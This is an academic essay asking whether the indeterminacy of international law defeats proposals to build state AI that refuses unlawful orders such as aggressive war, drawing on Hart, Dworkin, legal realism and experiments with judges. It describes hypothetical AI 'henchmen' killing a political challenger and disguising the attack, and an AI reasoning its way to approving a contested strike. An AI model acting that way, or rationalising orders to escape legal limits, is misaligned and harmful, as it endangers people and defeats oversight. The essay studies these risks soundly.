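# Legal indeterminacy as an objection to restraining state AI by law

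## The proposal to restrain state AI by law, and the objection to it

Governments are beginning to give AI systems work that officials and soldiers used to do. A state-loyal AI is built to carry out the aims and orders of one state. It would follow a bad order as readily as a good one, so some legal scholars want it designed to obey its state except where obeying would break the law. If that law includes international law, the AI should refuse to help start an illegal war.

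Legal indeterminacy means that the accepted legal materials and methods do not fix one answer to a legal question. The objection is that the international law on war is so indeterminate that the limit would be worthless. A capable AI loyal to its government could find a legal case for almost any attack the government wanted, so a limit triggered only by illegality would never apply. The objection extends to AI a debate that lawyers have had for about a century over how far legal rules settle cases.

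### Why an obedient AI could serve aggression

A government that wants to invade its neighbour needs many people to cooperate, from the staff officers who plan the campaign to the clerks who move the fuel, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make this point about tyranny at home. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police and the bureaucracy, whose staff may decline to help. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this imperfect loyalty a significant safeguard, but they expect it to weaken as AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer, take over the work. Unlike human officials, AI agents do not risk prison when they break the law.

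The same reasoning applies abroad. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi 2025) describes what changes when a state uses AI agents instead of people to break its treaties. The agents lack the scruples that make some people refuse, and they are less likely to leak. Foreign sanctions, travel bans, international prosecution and the prospect of punishment by a later government do not deter them. They may also be better at hiding who did what. The paper cites experiments in which people asked either a machine or another person to cheat for them, and the machines complied far more often. This result is consistent with the concern, though cheating in an experiment is very different from bombing a country.

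Human refusal is a limited safeguard, at least against unlawful war. A soldier's duty to disobey mostly concerns how a war is fought, as with an order to shoot prisoners. International criminal law treats launching an aggressive war as a crime of leaders, and it does not require a private or a pilot to judge whether the war is legal. Armies have fought plainly aggressive wars with few refusals. An AI that declined to join an unlawful war would therefore be doing something the law seldom requires of the people it replaces.

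### Loyal within the law

O'Keefe and his co-authors call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit, and on the instructions, of its principal, meaning whoever it works for. This definition doesn't settle whether the agent would break the law to help its principal. An agent they call an "AI henchman" would obey the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. They favour law-following AI instead, meaning agents that are loyal only within the law and refuse to break it even when nobody would find out.

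The refusal covers unlawful means as well as unlawful orders. An agent lawfully instructed to gather evidence against a suspect would still refuse to break into the suspect's phone without a warrant. O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine a president in 2032 who is losing to a challenger and orders a team of military AI agents to kill him. A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey, but these agents are henchmen and carry out the order. They take control of the challenger's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge, and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

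Broadly, a law-keyed restraint is a built-in limit that makes an AI refuse an order when it judges the act unlawful. The dispute is about this reliance on the AI's own judgment of the law.

Older writing assumed that someone would have to translate statutes into computer code, rule by rule. Language models can read law in ordinary prose, so O'Keefe and his co-authors propose giving agents a general disposition to obey the law, and testing for it before a government may deploy them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that the US Congress could make this a condition of funding the agents. O'Keefe and his co-authors want agents to follow central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, but they doubt that an agent must obey every minor rule and are open to letting it take some legal risk.

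Proponents also think a law-following AI should behave as if it accepted legal rules as standards for judging conduct, whatever, if anything, goes on inside it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this attitude the "internal point of view". He contrasted it with that of the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about law only as a forecast of what will happen to him. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that such an AI might respect the spirit of a law as well as its letter, which would make it less likely to exploit loopholes.

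Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to relations between states. Their treaty-following AI is an agent that carries out its state's instructions but refuses acts that would breach a designated treaty. In one version they sketch, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach, works through the plausible readings of each, and consults other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body if the text is unclear. It then estimates the risk of a breach and refuses if it exceeds a level that the treaty or the arbitral body has set. The attraction for states is that a government that could show its agents to be treaty-following could credibly reassure a rival without letting foreign inspectors into its most secret facilities.

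Neither proposal is quite a restraint on going to war. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue most strongly for law-following agents in policing, surveillance, prosecution and prisons, although the longer article adds the military and the intelligence services. Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on new treaties about advanced AI, and leave an AI that follows international law as a whole to later work. An AI that is loyal to a state but refuses to take part in unlawful wars would need to combine O'Keefe's general obedience to law with Maas and Olasunkanmi's extension to international law.

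### Why law, and not the developer's values

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that an AI that does whatever its principal wants is unsafe, because some principals want terrible things. A developer could train the AI on ethical principles instead. O'Keefe and his co-authors think some of that is desirable, but they are wary of relying on it, mainly out of concern for legitimacy, since developers are a small and unrepresentative group. When Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, many people concluded that a company was imposing its politics through its product. In a republic, at least, elected legislators make the law, and independent courts review and interpret it. The law's moral authority is imperfect, but the authors argue that no other single source of values has more.

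They also point to some practical advantages of law. People agree far more about where to find the law than about where to find ethics, legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and law has procedures for settling disputes about what it means. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that when people cannot agree whether an act is right, there is often still a formal way to determine whether it is lawful. They present compliance with law as a minimum, to which developers can add other safeguards.

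The argument for using treaties rests on consent. No world electorate voted for them, but states negotiated and accepted them, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think this gives a treaty a better claim to guide a state's AI than a code written by a company, a campaigning organisation or a single government. The point has some force in war. A general forbidden to attack by a software firm's ethics team could reasonably question the team's democratic authority, but would find it harder to object to a rule in a treaty that the general's own state had signed.

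The practical advantages of law depend more on the setting. A procedure for settling disputes is very valuable in a country whose government obeys the courts, though even there, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a judge. Rules that govern relations between states are much less likely to reach one.

### The law on the use of force

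International law has no legislature. States make most of it by treaty, which binds the states that join, or by custom, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Custom binds even states that have signed no treaty, with narrow exceptions. The central rules on when a state may use force are in the Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Customary rules on the use of force also apply.

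Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51 contains the main exception. "If an armed attack occurs" against a member, that member keeps its "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence until the Security Council has taken the steps needed to keep the peace. "Collective" means that one state may help defend another. A state that uses the right must report to the Council immediately. The Council may also authorise force.

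On paper this scheme is strict, with a broad ban and few exceptions. But much depends on what counts as an armed attack and when one "occurs", and governments have put forward doctrines that broaden both considerably.

The state that wants to use force is the first to answer those questions, and its answer is often final. No court has compulsory jurisdiction over all states. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in a treaty, for the one case, or by a general declaration in advance. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such a declaration, many of them with reservations, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has made one. The Council can act against any state, but each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, including one about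 its own war.

### How open is "open"?

Radical indeterminacy is the thesis that the law can be made to support any answer to any question. It is easily confused with underdeterminacy, the weaker thesis that the law rules out some answers but often permits more than one.

If the radical thesis is true, the objection's conclusion about law follows directly. The weaker thesis might be enough if the law leaves open the legality of most wars that governments actually want to fight. If it settles most of those cases, the proposed restraint has settled law to rely on.

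Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe and want to align AI with law, grant that law is often indeterminate and contested. They reply that any instructions in ordinary language have the same problem, and that law at least offers partial remedies, such as precedent and established methods of interpretation. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rather have the AI follow a company's list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AI under such principles already has to choose among plausible readings, without the appeal courts that check human judges. But law's remedies work best where courts sit regularly and the parties have to appear, and a decision to go to war seldom meets either condition.

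### The objection, step by step

The objection can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A respectable legal case can be built for almost any use of force.
2. A capable AI that is loyal to its state will find that case, or will accept it when the state offers it.
3. No independent authority settles the matter in time.
4. So a restraint that only unlawfulness triggers will not stop the state.

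The word "respectable" matters in premise (1) because bad arguments exist for every position, and a competent AI could reject most of them. The premise requires arguments that trained international lawyers would take seriously, even if many of them disagreed. Premise (2) can hold even if the AI is honest. O'Keefe and his co-authors themselves ask how anyone could tell an agent that is making a good-faith effort to read the law from one that is rationalising.

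In a hypothetical case, a state's neighbour is finishing a missile site forty kilometres from their shared border. The neighbour has fired nothing, but its president has made threatening speeches, and eight months ago a militia carrying its weapons killed eleven soldiers at a frontier post. The state's government orders the AI that plans and runs its air operations to destroy the site before dawn.

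The AI's law-keyed restraint works as its designers intended. The AI notes that the strike is a use of force on another state's territory, that Article 2(4) forbids it on its face, and that the Security Council has not authorised it. It then considers whether an armed attack has occurred under Article 51. Perhaps the militia's raid was one and the neighbour is answerable for it, or perhaps an attack from the new site is so close that waiting would be absurd. The foreign ministry's lawyers send a twelve-page opinion arguing both. The AI checks the opinion, finds that states and scholars have defended each step, judges the strike lawful and carries it out. The neighbour protests to the Council after the site has been destroyed, but a state friendly to the attacker holds a veto there. The neighbour would also like to sue, but the attacker has never accepted the court's jurisdiction.

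If the order had been to seize the neighbour's coastal province for its gas, the AI would have had far less basis for arguing that the order was lawful. Judging how much less is part of assessing (1), and requires a close look at the law of self-defence and at legal argument in general. Whether (2) is true depends on how developers build and train the AI, and whether (3) is true depends on institutions that states could in principle change. The step to (4) also needs testing, because it assumes that an AI with an arguable legal case for an order should carry it out.

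## Hart's open texture: general rules have unclear edges

The objection's first premise is that a respectable legal case exists for almost any use of force. The most familiar reason to believe this is that legal language is vague. The UN Charter relies on general terms such as "armed attack", and people can argue about what they cover. Hart gave the standard account of how much doubt such terms create, and he thought many American lawyers of his time had exaggerated that doubt.

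### The core and the penumbra

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart concluded that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with it, but that it also has a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the clear cases and lack others.

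The example probably came from a real dispute. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces it to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the US Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

In the core, an official can simply apply the rule. In the penumbra, the official can deduce what follows if a toy car is a vehicle, but not whether it is one. Deciding that requires what Hart called discretion, which has limits. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) compared the task to following a precedent. The official asks whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in relevant respects, given the rule's purpose and the rest of the legal system. Officials might reasonably disagree about the toy car, but that doubt would not allow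 them to let in a bus.

Each decision can also leave less for the next official to decide. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court bans a moped because it can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and holds that this danger outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then ban a motorised scooter that presents the same danger, and must admit a child's tricycle, which doesn't. An ambulance raises a consideration that no earlier court has weighed, so the next court can decide either way. The law therefore tends to become more definite over time in a country with busy courts. International courts have decided few cases on the use of force, so they have narrowed the penumbra there much less.

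### Why lawmakers cannot remove the doubt

Hart took the phrase "open texture" from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In a 1945 paper on verification, Waismann argued that even a word that has never caused trouble could become vague in circumstances nobody has imagined, and he called this permanent possibility open texture. He asked, for example, what we should say about a creature that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. Hart used the phrase more broadly, to include the ordinary borderline cases that courts see regularly.

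Hart argued that lawmakers cannot prevent unclear cases because they do not know every combination of facts that will arise and, partly for that reason, their aims are incomplete. When a town council bans vehicles from the park, it has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and it has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of their drivers. Nobody thought of a child's electric toy car, so the council has not decided whether quiet matters more than the child's pleasure. When a toy car turns up, an official has to choose between the two interests, and the choice makes the council's original aim more definite.

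A council could try to avoid this by defining a vehicle as anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself. That would ban the electric toy car and admit bicycles, whether or not that made sense. Hart thought lawmakers should not want a rule that settled every case in advance, because they would be deciding future cases without knowing what was at stake in them. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, therefore reads Hart as defending some official discretion mainly on policy grounds, not deducing it from the nature of language. On this reading, lawmakers who distrusted the officials could reasonably prefer a rigid rule and accept some silly results.

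A capable AI might foresee far more facts than a town council could. That would help with Hart's first difficulty, but much less with the second. If the lawmakers never chose between quiet and toy cars, the AI has no past choice to discover, however much it knows.

How unclear a rule is also depends on its subject. Hart observed that a legislature can simply forbid killing and list the exceptions, such as self-defence, because few circumstances change our view of killing. It cannot list everything a careful driver must do, so it requires reasonable care and leaves drivers and courts to work out what that means. The Charter's rules on force look more like the law on killing, with a broad prohibition and an exception for self-defence. In a criminal trial, however, a court decides whether the killer qualifies for the exception.

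International law also includes customary rules, which no authoritative text sets out. Hart contrasted a father who tells his son that men and boys must take off their hats in church with one who takes off his own hat and tells the boy to copy him. The boy who has only the example must guess whether it matters which hand he uses, or when he may put the hat back on. Treaties resemble the spoken instruction, while custom is closer to the example and often leaves more to work out.

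### Fuller: purpose matters even in the core

Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard, thought that Hart trusted words too much. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that ordinary cars seem like easy cases only because we already know roughly what the rule is for. Whether the council wanted quiet or safety, it would want to exclude a noisy car.

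Fuller added a second example, a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, dozes off sitting upright. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge would be unfaithful to the law if he released the first man, the only one who had slept, and fined the second.

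Schauer replies that the truck makes a good example only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have thought of the vehicle rule. The words must therefore carry some meaning before anyone considers the rule's purpose. Schauer also argues that if meaning depended entirely on the occasion, we could not understand new sentences. For example, an American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still learn a good deal from a New Zealand statute on it.

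This answers Fuller on meaning, but he was right that in practice officials sometimes let a rule's purpose override its clear words. A government could exploit this by arguing that an attack the Charter appears to forbid would serve the Charter's purpose of keeping the peace. But Fuller thought purpose guided judges rather than letting them justify anything, and an argument from purpose can be as implausible as an argument from words. Invading a neighbour to take its land, for example, both violates the Charter's text and defeats its purpose.

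### Dworkin: principles leave a right answer

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, objected that Hart had left judges too much discretion. He argued that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, but judges must weigh a principle, such as "nobody should profit from their own wrong", against other principles.

One of Dworkin's favourite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. As Schauer notes, the majority and the dissent both accepted that the plain words of the statute gave him the property, but the court refused to let him have it. Dworkin thought the judges were applying a principle that was already part of the law. In his view, a judge in a hard case should look for the principles that best fit the settled law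 and give it the best moral justification. He believed that there is almost always a right answer of this kind, even when good lawyers disagree about what it is.

Hart replied that principles conflict too. A judge who appeals to one principle may find that another supports the other side, and unless the law ranks them, the judge still has to choose. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro quotes Hart's later admission that it was "a serious mistake" not to have stressed that legal principles can carry weight without being conclusive. But Hart denied ever having claimed that law consists only of all-or-nothing rules, and he still thought that the law sometimes leaves a case unsettled.

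If Dworkin is right, the objection to restraining AI by law looks weaker, because even when a war's legality is doubtful, the legal question has a correct answer. To find it, the AI would still have to make a moral judgment about which principles best justify the existing law. An AI loyal to one state might well favour that state's view. Governments also disagree about political morality more deeply than judges in one country usually do, so respectable lawyers could go on defending opposite answers even if one of them was right.

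### Rule-scepticism and the game of scorer's discretion

Rule-sceptics hold that legal rules are a myth, and that law is just what courts decide and predictions of what they will decide. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart pointed out that courts themselves depend on rules. Without rules that give certain people the authority to judge, a court's decision would be no different from anyone else's opinion.

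Hart also suspected that some sceptics were disappointed absolutists. They expected rules to settle everything, found that rules have exceptions nobody can list in full, and concluded that there were no rules. He replied that "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." For example, breaking a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill doesn't show that promises never bind you.

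Sceptics also argue that judges decide by hunch and look for a rule afterwards. Hart accepted that some judges do this, but a person can follow a rule without thinking about it, as a chess player may when moving a bishop diagonally. We can tell partly from how the player responds when someone challenges the move, and from whether they criticise other people's illegal moves and admit their own. Hart thought such tests fallible but often good enough. One could test an AI similarly, by checking whether it reads the law the same way when a rival state, rather than its own, wants to use force.

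Hart considered the argument from finality the most interesting one. It holds that the law is whatever a supreme court says it is, because nobody within the legal system can overrule the court. Hart replied that a final ruling can still be mistaken, and used a game to show how. At first the players keep score themselves, and usually agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman hasn't moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake, because the scoring rule has not changed. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer could never be wrong because the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he did not deny that judges have discretion, only that they have as much as the scorer in that second game.

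International law is closer to a game without an official scorer. In chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that it has rules but no legislature or compulsory courts, and arguably no agreed master test for identifying those rules. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law*, criticises Hart for handling this comparison with national law obtusely. Whether or not that criticism is fair, players can keep score without an official, and a player who invents runs is cheating. But each state has an interest in the result. If an AI accepted whatever reading its government proposed, the two would be playing scorer's discretion, with the government as scorer. Hart's argument gives us grounds to say that they have stopped applying the law, but it does not prevent them from stopping. He also acknowledged that a rule ceases to exist if enough of the people responsible for applying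 it abandon it for long enough.

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a deeper doubt about rules from Ludwig Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and when asked for 68 plus 57 you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both meanings, and if you cite a further rule to explain what you meant, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. Kripke responded that we can speak of correct answers only because a community of speakers broadly agrees in practice. If the sceptic is right, the problem affects arithmetic and traffic law as much as the UN Charter, so it gives us no reason to think that the law on war is especially uncertain. It would also affect a government's orders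 to its AI, so the government could hardly use the doubt to escape a legal limit while expecting the AI to understand an order to attack.

### What counts as an "armed attack"

The term "armed attack" in Article 51 has a clear core. If 80,000 soldiers cross a border behind an artillery barrage and march on the capital, that is an armed attack on any reasonable reading. An invader who wants a legal excuse will usually have to dispute the facts rather than the meaning of the term. In 1939, for example, German forces staged a raid on their own radio station at Gleiwitz and blamed it on Poland, a lie that clearer wording would not have prevented.

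By contrast, a president who calls a neighbouring ruler a thief and a coward on television has not launched an armed attack. Someone could write a legal opinion arguing that the insult was an armed attack, but competent international lawyers would not take it seriously.

A cyber operation can be much harder to classify. Suppose hackers working for one state shut down another's power grid for two days. They fire no weapons and cross no border, and engineers restore the supply without replacing any equipment, all of which counts against calling the operation an armed attack. But a foreign government has deliberately cut the power to hospitals and water pumps, which in 1945 would probably have required bombs or saboteurs. The drafters of the Charter could not foresee computer networks and never decided whether a state could answer a two-day blackout with force, so an honest lawyer could reach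 either conclusion.

Even here the doubt has limits, since a ten-minute blackout would be a weaker case of armed attack, and one that lasted all winter and killed thousands of people would be a much stronger one. Calling the blackout an armed attack also wouldn't settle what the victim may do about it. Customary law requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, and no serious reading of those requirements would allow the victim to annex a province in return.

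Hart complained that legal theorists had become preoccupied with the penumbra, and he was surely right that most cases in everyday law are clear. This may be less true of wars. Schauer mentions a similar problem with lawsuits, which are a skewed sample of legal disputes because people seldom litigate the obvious ones. A government that wants legal cover can also choose its operations with the law in mind, perhaps by shutting down a power grid it would otherwise have bombed. So doubtful cases may be much more common among the wars governments want to fight than among all the wars one could imagine.

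Open texture therefore lends some support to the AI that approved the strike on the missile site. Its government relied on a militia's raid and on the danger of an attack that had not yet begun, and both raise real doubts about what Article 51 covers. An AI that approved seizing the neighbour's coastal province for its gas would get no such support. Because open texture does not make almost any use of force justifiable, the first premise needs a stronger argument. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi offers one. He finds international law indeterminate but denies that vague words are the cause.

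## The realist and critical arguments: accepted methods yield opposite results

Koskenniemi built on an American tradition of doubt about legal rules that goes back to the 1890s. Its writers thought that even a precisely worded rule could leave the outcome of a case open, because lawyers have several accepted ways of reading the same statute or precedent, and these often lead to opposite results. The legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s made this argument about the disputed cases that reach appeal courts. In the 1970s and 1980s the critical legal studies movement extended it to all of law. The objection to restraining state AI by law depends on roughly this broader claim.

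### Law as a prediction of what courts will do

The realists started from Holmes. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he argued that people pay lawyers to predict when courts will order the state to take their money or liberty. His "bad man" wants to know this as much as anyone. Holmes therefore defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this definition, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

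Predicting what courts will do requires knowing what influences judges, and Holmes doubted that it was logic. He observed that a lawyer can put any conclusion in logical form. A judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, and the decision to do so depends on the judge's view of policy or business practice, which the opinion may never mention.

A well-known flaw in the prediction theory as a definition of law is that a judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict their own ruling. The definition also fits war badly. If a government has never accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, its advisers can usually predict that no court will rule on its war, and by Holmes's definition the war would then break no law. But Holmes's claim about what influences judges does not depend on his definition, and the realists developed that claim.

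### Opposite readings of statutes and precedents

Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, tried to show that a judge can reach either result in a case by orthodox methods. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (1950), he set out 28 pairs of canons, the maxims that American courts use to interpret statutes. He labelled one member of each pair "thrust" and the other "parry". One thrust holds that a court must give effect to plain and unambiguous language. The parry is that the court need not do so if a literal reading would have absurd or mischievous consequences or defeat the statute's evident purpose. Another thrust holds that a statute that mentions one thing excludes others, and the parry is that the thing mentioned may be only an example.

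International lawyers use versions of the same maxims, and both pairs apply to the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51. Opponents of the strike on the missile site would argue that the words are plain, and that mentioning an armed attack rules out force before one. The government's lawyers would answer that making a state wait for the first missile to land is absurd, and that the drafters mentioned an armed attack as the typical occasion for self-defence, not the only one.

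The paired canons are less evenly matched than the fencing terms suggest. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, replied in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that a canon is only one indication of meaning and gives way when stronger indications point elsewhere. An exception for absurd results applies only if the result is absurd. Forbidding a state to annex its neighbour's gas fields is not absurd, so the invading state cannot rely on that exception.

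Precedents allow judges similar freedom. In lectures to new law students, published as *The Bramble Bush* (1930), Llewellyn described two respectable ways of treating an earlier decision. On the strict view, a judge who dislikes the decision confines it to its facts, if necessary so narrowly that it covers only "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". On the loose view, a judge who likes the decision takes a general statement from the opinion and applies it to different facts. Judges use both, sometimes in the same opinion, and no further rule determines which they should use.

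In *Some Realism about Realism* (1931), Llewellyn limited this point to cases "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable". He later argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that experienced lawyers could forecast appeals rather well because of "steadying factors", which include judges' common training, opposing lawyers who argue both sides, a bench of several judges and published reasons. A government deciding overnight whether to bomb a missile site has trained lawyers, but no opposing lawyers argue the other side, and the government may never publish the advice it receives.

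### Failing to justify a decision and failing to explain it

In *Naturalizing Jurisprudence* (2007), the philosopher Brian Leiter distinguishes the claim that legal reasons fail to justify a single outcome from the claim that they fail to explain why the judge chose the outcome. If a judge takes a bribe, the law may have justified only one result, but the bribe explains the ruling. Where the law justifies more than one result, something else has to explain the choice, and Leiter reads the realists as holding that judges respond mainly to what seems fair on the facts.

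The objection to restraining state AI depends on the claim that the law can justify opposite answers to the same question. If officials ignore clear law because they want a war, that is a reason to give the work to an AI that takes the law more seriously, as O'Keefe and his co-authors propose. But taking the law seriously is not enough to stop the war if the law justifies calling it either legal or illegal.

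### Critical legal studies: contradictory principles

Critical legal studies was a left-wing movement in American law schools that held its first conference in 1977. Its members traced indeterminacy to conflicts between values within the law. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), Duncan Kennedy of Harvard described two opposed attitudes in the law of contracts, property and accidents. Individualism lets people pursue their own interests as long as they respect other people's rights, while altruism requires them to share and make sacrifices. A court that holds one buyer to a bad bargain may release another because the seller exploited her ignorance. Kennedy thought no higher principle reconciled the two attitudes.

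Roberto Unger developed this into a method in *The Critical Legal Studies Movement* (1983). Contract law starts from the principle that people may choose whom to deal with and on what terms. But it also contains what Unger called counterprinciples. One is that freedom of contract must not damage communal life, so courts hesitate to treat promises within a family as contracts. Another leads courts to refuse to enforce some grossly unfair bargains. Lawyers usually treat these counterprinciples as narrow exceptions, but Unger argued that a lawyer could start from one of them and rebuild much of the field around it.

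Joseph Singer argued in *The Player and the Cards* (1984) that a set of rules could settle every case only if the rules covered all cases, did not contradict each other, directed the judge to one result and governed their own revision. He thought existing law fell well short of this, but he did not think results were random. Lawyers can often predict them because judges share conventions and political assumptions. Judges with different assumptions could reach other results from the same legal materials.

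This is a more plausible version of radical indeterminacy than the claim that a court could reach any result tomorrow. On this version, seizing a province for its gas looks obviously illegal because of what lawyers currently assume, not because of anything fixed in the legal materials.

Kennedy later gave a more qualified account. *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986) describes a hypothetical judge who wants to rule for striking bus drivers who have lain down in the street to stop their employer's buses. At first, the judge thinks the law is against the strikers. The judge searches the cases and statutes for a reading on which they win, but may not find one in the time available. Kennedy compared the legal materials to a pile of bricks, which limits what a builder can make but allows more than one building. On this account, how much the law constrains a decision depends partly on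 how much legal work someone can do, and a capable AI could do a great deal of it overnight.

### The reply from easy cases

Lawrence Solum attacked the radical thesis in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), largely by distinguishing it from underdeterminacy. The radical thesis is true of a case only if every imaginable result is defensible, meaning that someone could reconcile it with the legal materials. Two canons that point opposite ways show that at least two results are defensible, but not that every result is.

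Anyone who holds the radical thesis about the whole law therefore has to defend it for easy cases too. Schauer's *Easy Cases* (1985) had already drawn attention to these. The US Constitution gives each state two senators and requires a president to be at least 35, and nobody needs a theory of interpretation to see that a 28-year-old does not qualify. The law on the use of force also has easy cases, such as its prohibition on Denmark shelling Gothenburg in response to Swedish trawlers undercutting Danish fishermen.

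Singer could reply that such cases are easy only because lawyers share certain assumptions. This may not matter much for restraining an AI. If trained lawyers everywhere reject a reading, an AI that reasons by their methods should reject it too, whatever the source of their agreement. Singer's point is stronger over longer periods, because assumptions change. A powerful state that repeats an unusual reading for twenty years may lead other states to accept it.

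In *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989), Ken Kress concluded that law is at most moderately indeterminate because so many cases are easy. He answered the argument from contradictory principles by saying that two principles can conflict without leaving the result open, since one may far outweigh the other in the case at hand. Like Dworkin, he denied that disagreement among lawyers proves there is no right answer.

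Kress also argued that moderate indeterminacy does little damage to the legitimacy of courts. His argument is easier to accept for judges, because the legal system appoints them to choose when the law leaves a choice, than for a government that chooses the interpretation permitting its own war.

### Which disputes reach a court, and which wars states fight

The realists took much of their evidence from the published decisions of appeal courts, which are skewed in the way Schauer noted in lawsuits. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained how this skew arises in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose an injured worker claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. If both sides expect the worker to win, they save money by settling. They will go to trial only if the worker rates the claim's chance of success more than 40 percentage points higher than the employer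 does. Well-advised parties seldom disagree that much unless the case is close.

Appeals filter the disputes again, because the loser has little reason to pay for one without some hope of winning. According to *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), scholars usually hold that a judge can work out which side the law favors in most prospective lawsuits, and that the serious doubt concerns the rare cases that reach the highest courts.

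No court screens decisions to go to war. A litigant with a hopeless case gives up because losing is expensive, but a government that expects no judgment lacks that reason to hold back, so some wars are plainly unlawful. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it annexed within a week, and the Security Council unanimously declared the annexation void. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it told the Council that it was acting in self-defence under Article 51, but the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore the invasion as aggression in violation of Article 2(4). An AI would have had firm legal grounds for refusing to take part in either invasion, and both are evidence against the premise that a respectable legal case exists for almost any use of force.

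Weaker filters operate before a war. Governments drop some plans because their own lawyers or their allies object, and the public may never hear of them. An AI whose restraint was tied to the law would add another filter and its own selection effect. If the AI reliably refused clearly illegal orders, officials would tend to stop giving them. Most of the orders it still received would be arguable, and it might approve many of them. An observer who saw only the approvals could conclude that the restraint never blocks an order, much as someone who read only appeal reports could conclude that the law never settles anything.

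### Experiments with judges

Published cases are also poor evidence of what influences judges' decisions, because they differ from one another in many ways at once. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, ran an experiment instead. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a fictional appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court that tried crimes from the wars there in the 1990s.

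The study's *Online Appendix* contains the papers that the judges read. In the case, the most senior general of a state neighbouring Bosnia had supplied ammunition, fuel and salaried officers to an armed group there, knowing that it was committing atrocities against civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, so the question on appeal was whether the offence required him to have done so.

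Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that rejected the requirement, and others received one that appeared to impose it. Judges could find grounds for setting aside either precedent. The defendant, a general, was either a Croat who expressed deep regret and had joined a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who had told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of his country's enemies had died. His attitude had no bearing on the legal question.

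The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors who answered a survey had expected it to matter more than the defendant's identity. With the precedent that favoured the prosecution, 11 of 18 judges upheld the conviction, and with the one that favoured the defence, 9 of 14 did. By contrast, 13 of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction and only 7 of 17 upheld the Croat's, a gap of 45 percentage points. The judges' written reasons focused on law and policy and almost never mentioned the defendant's character, though one judge alluded to his remorse.

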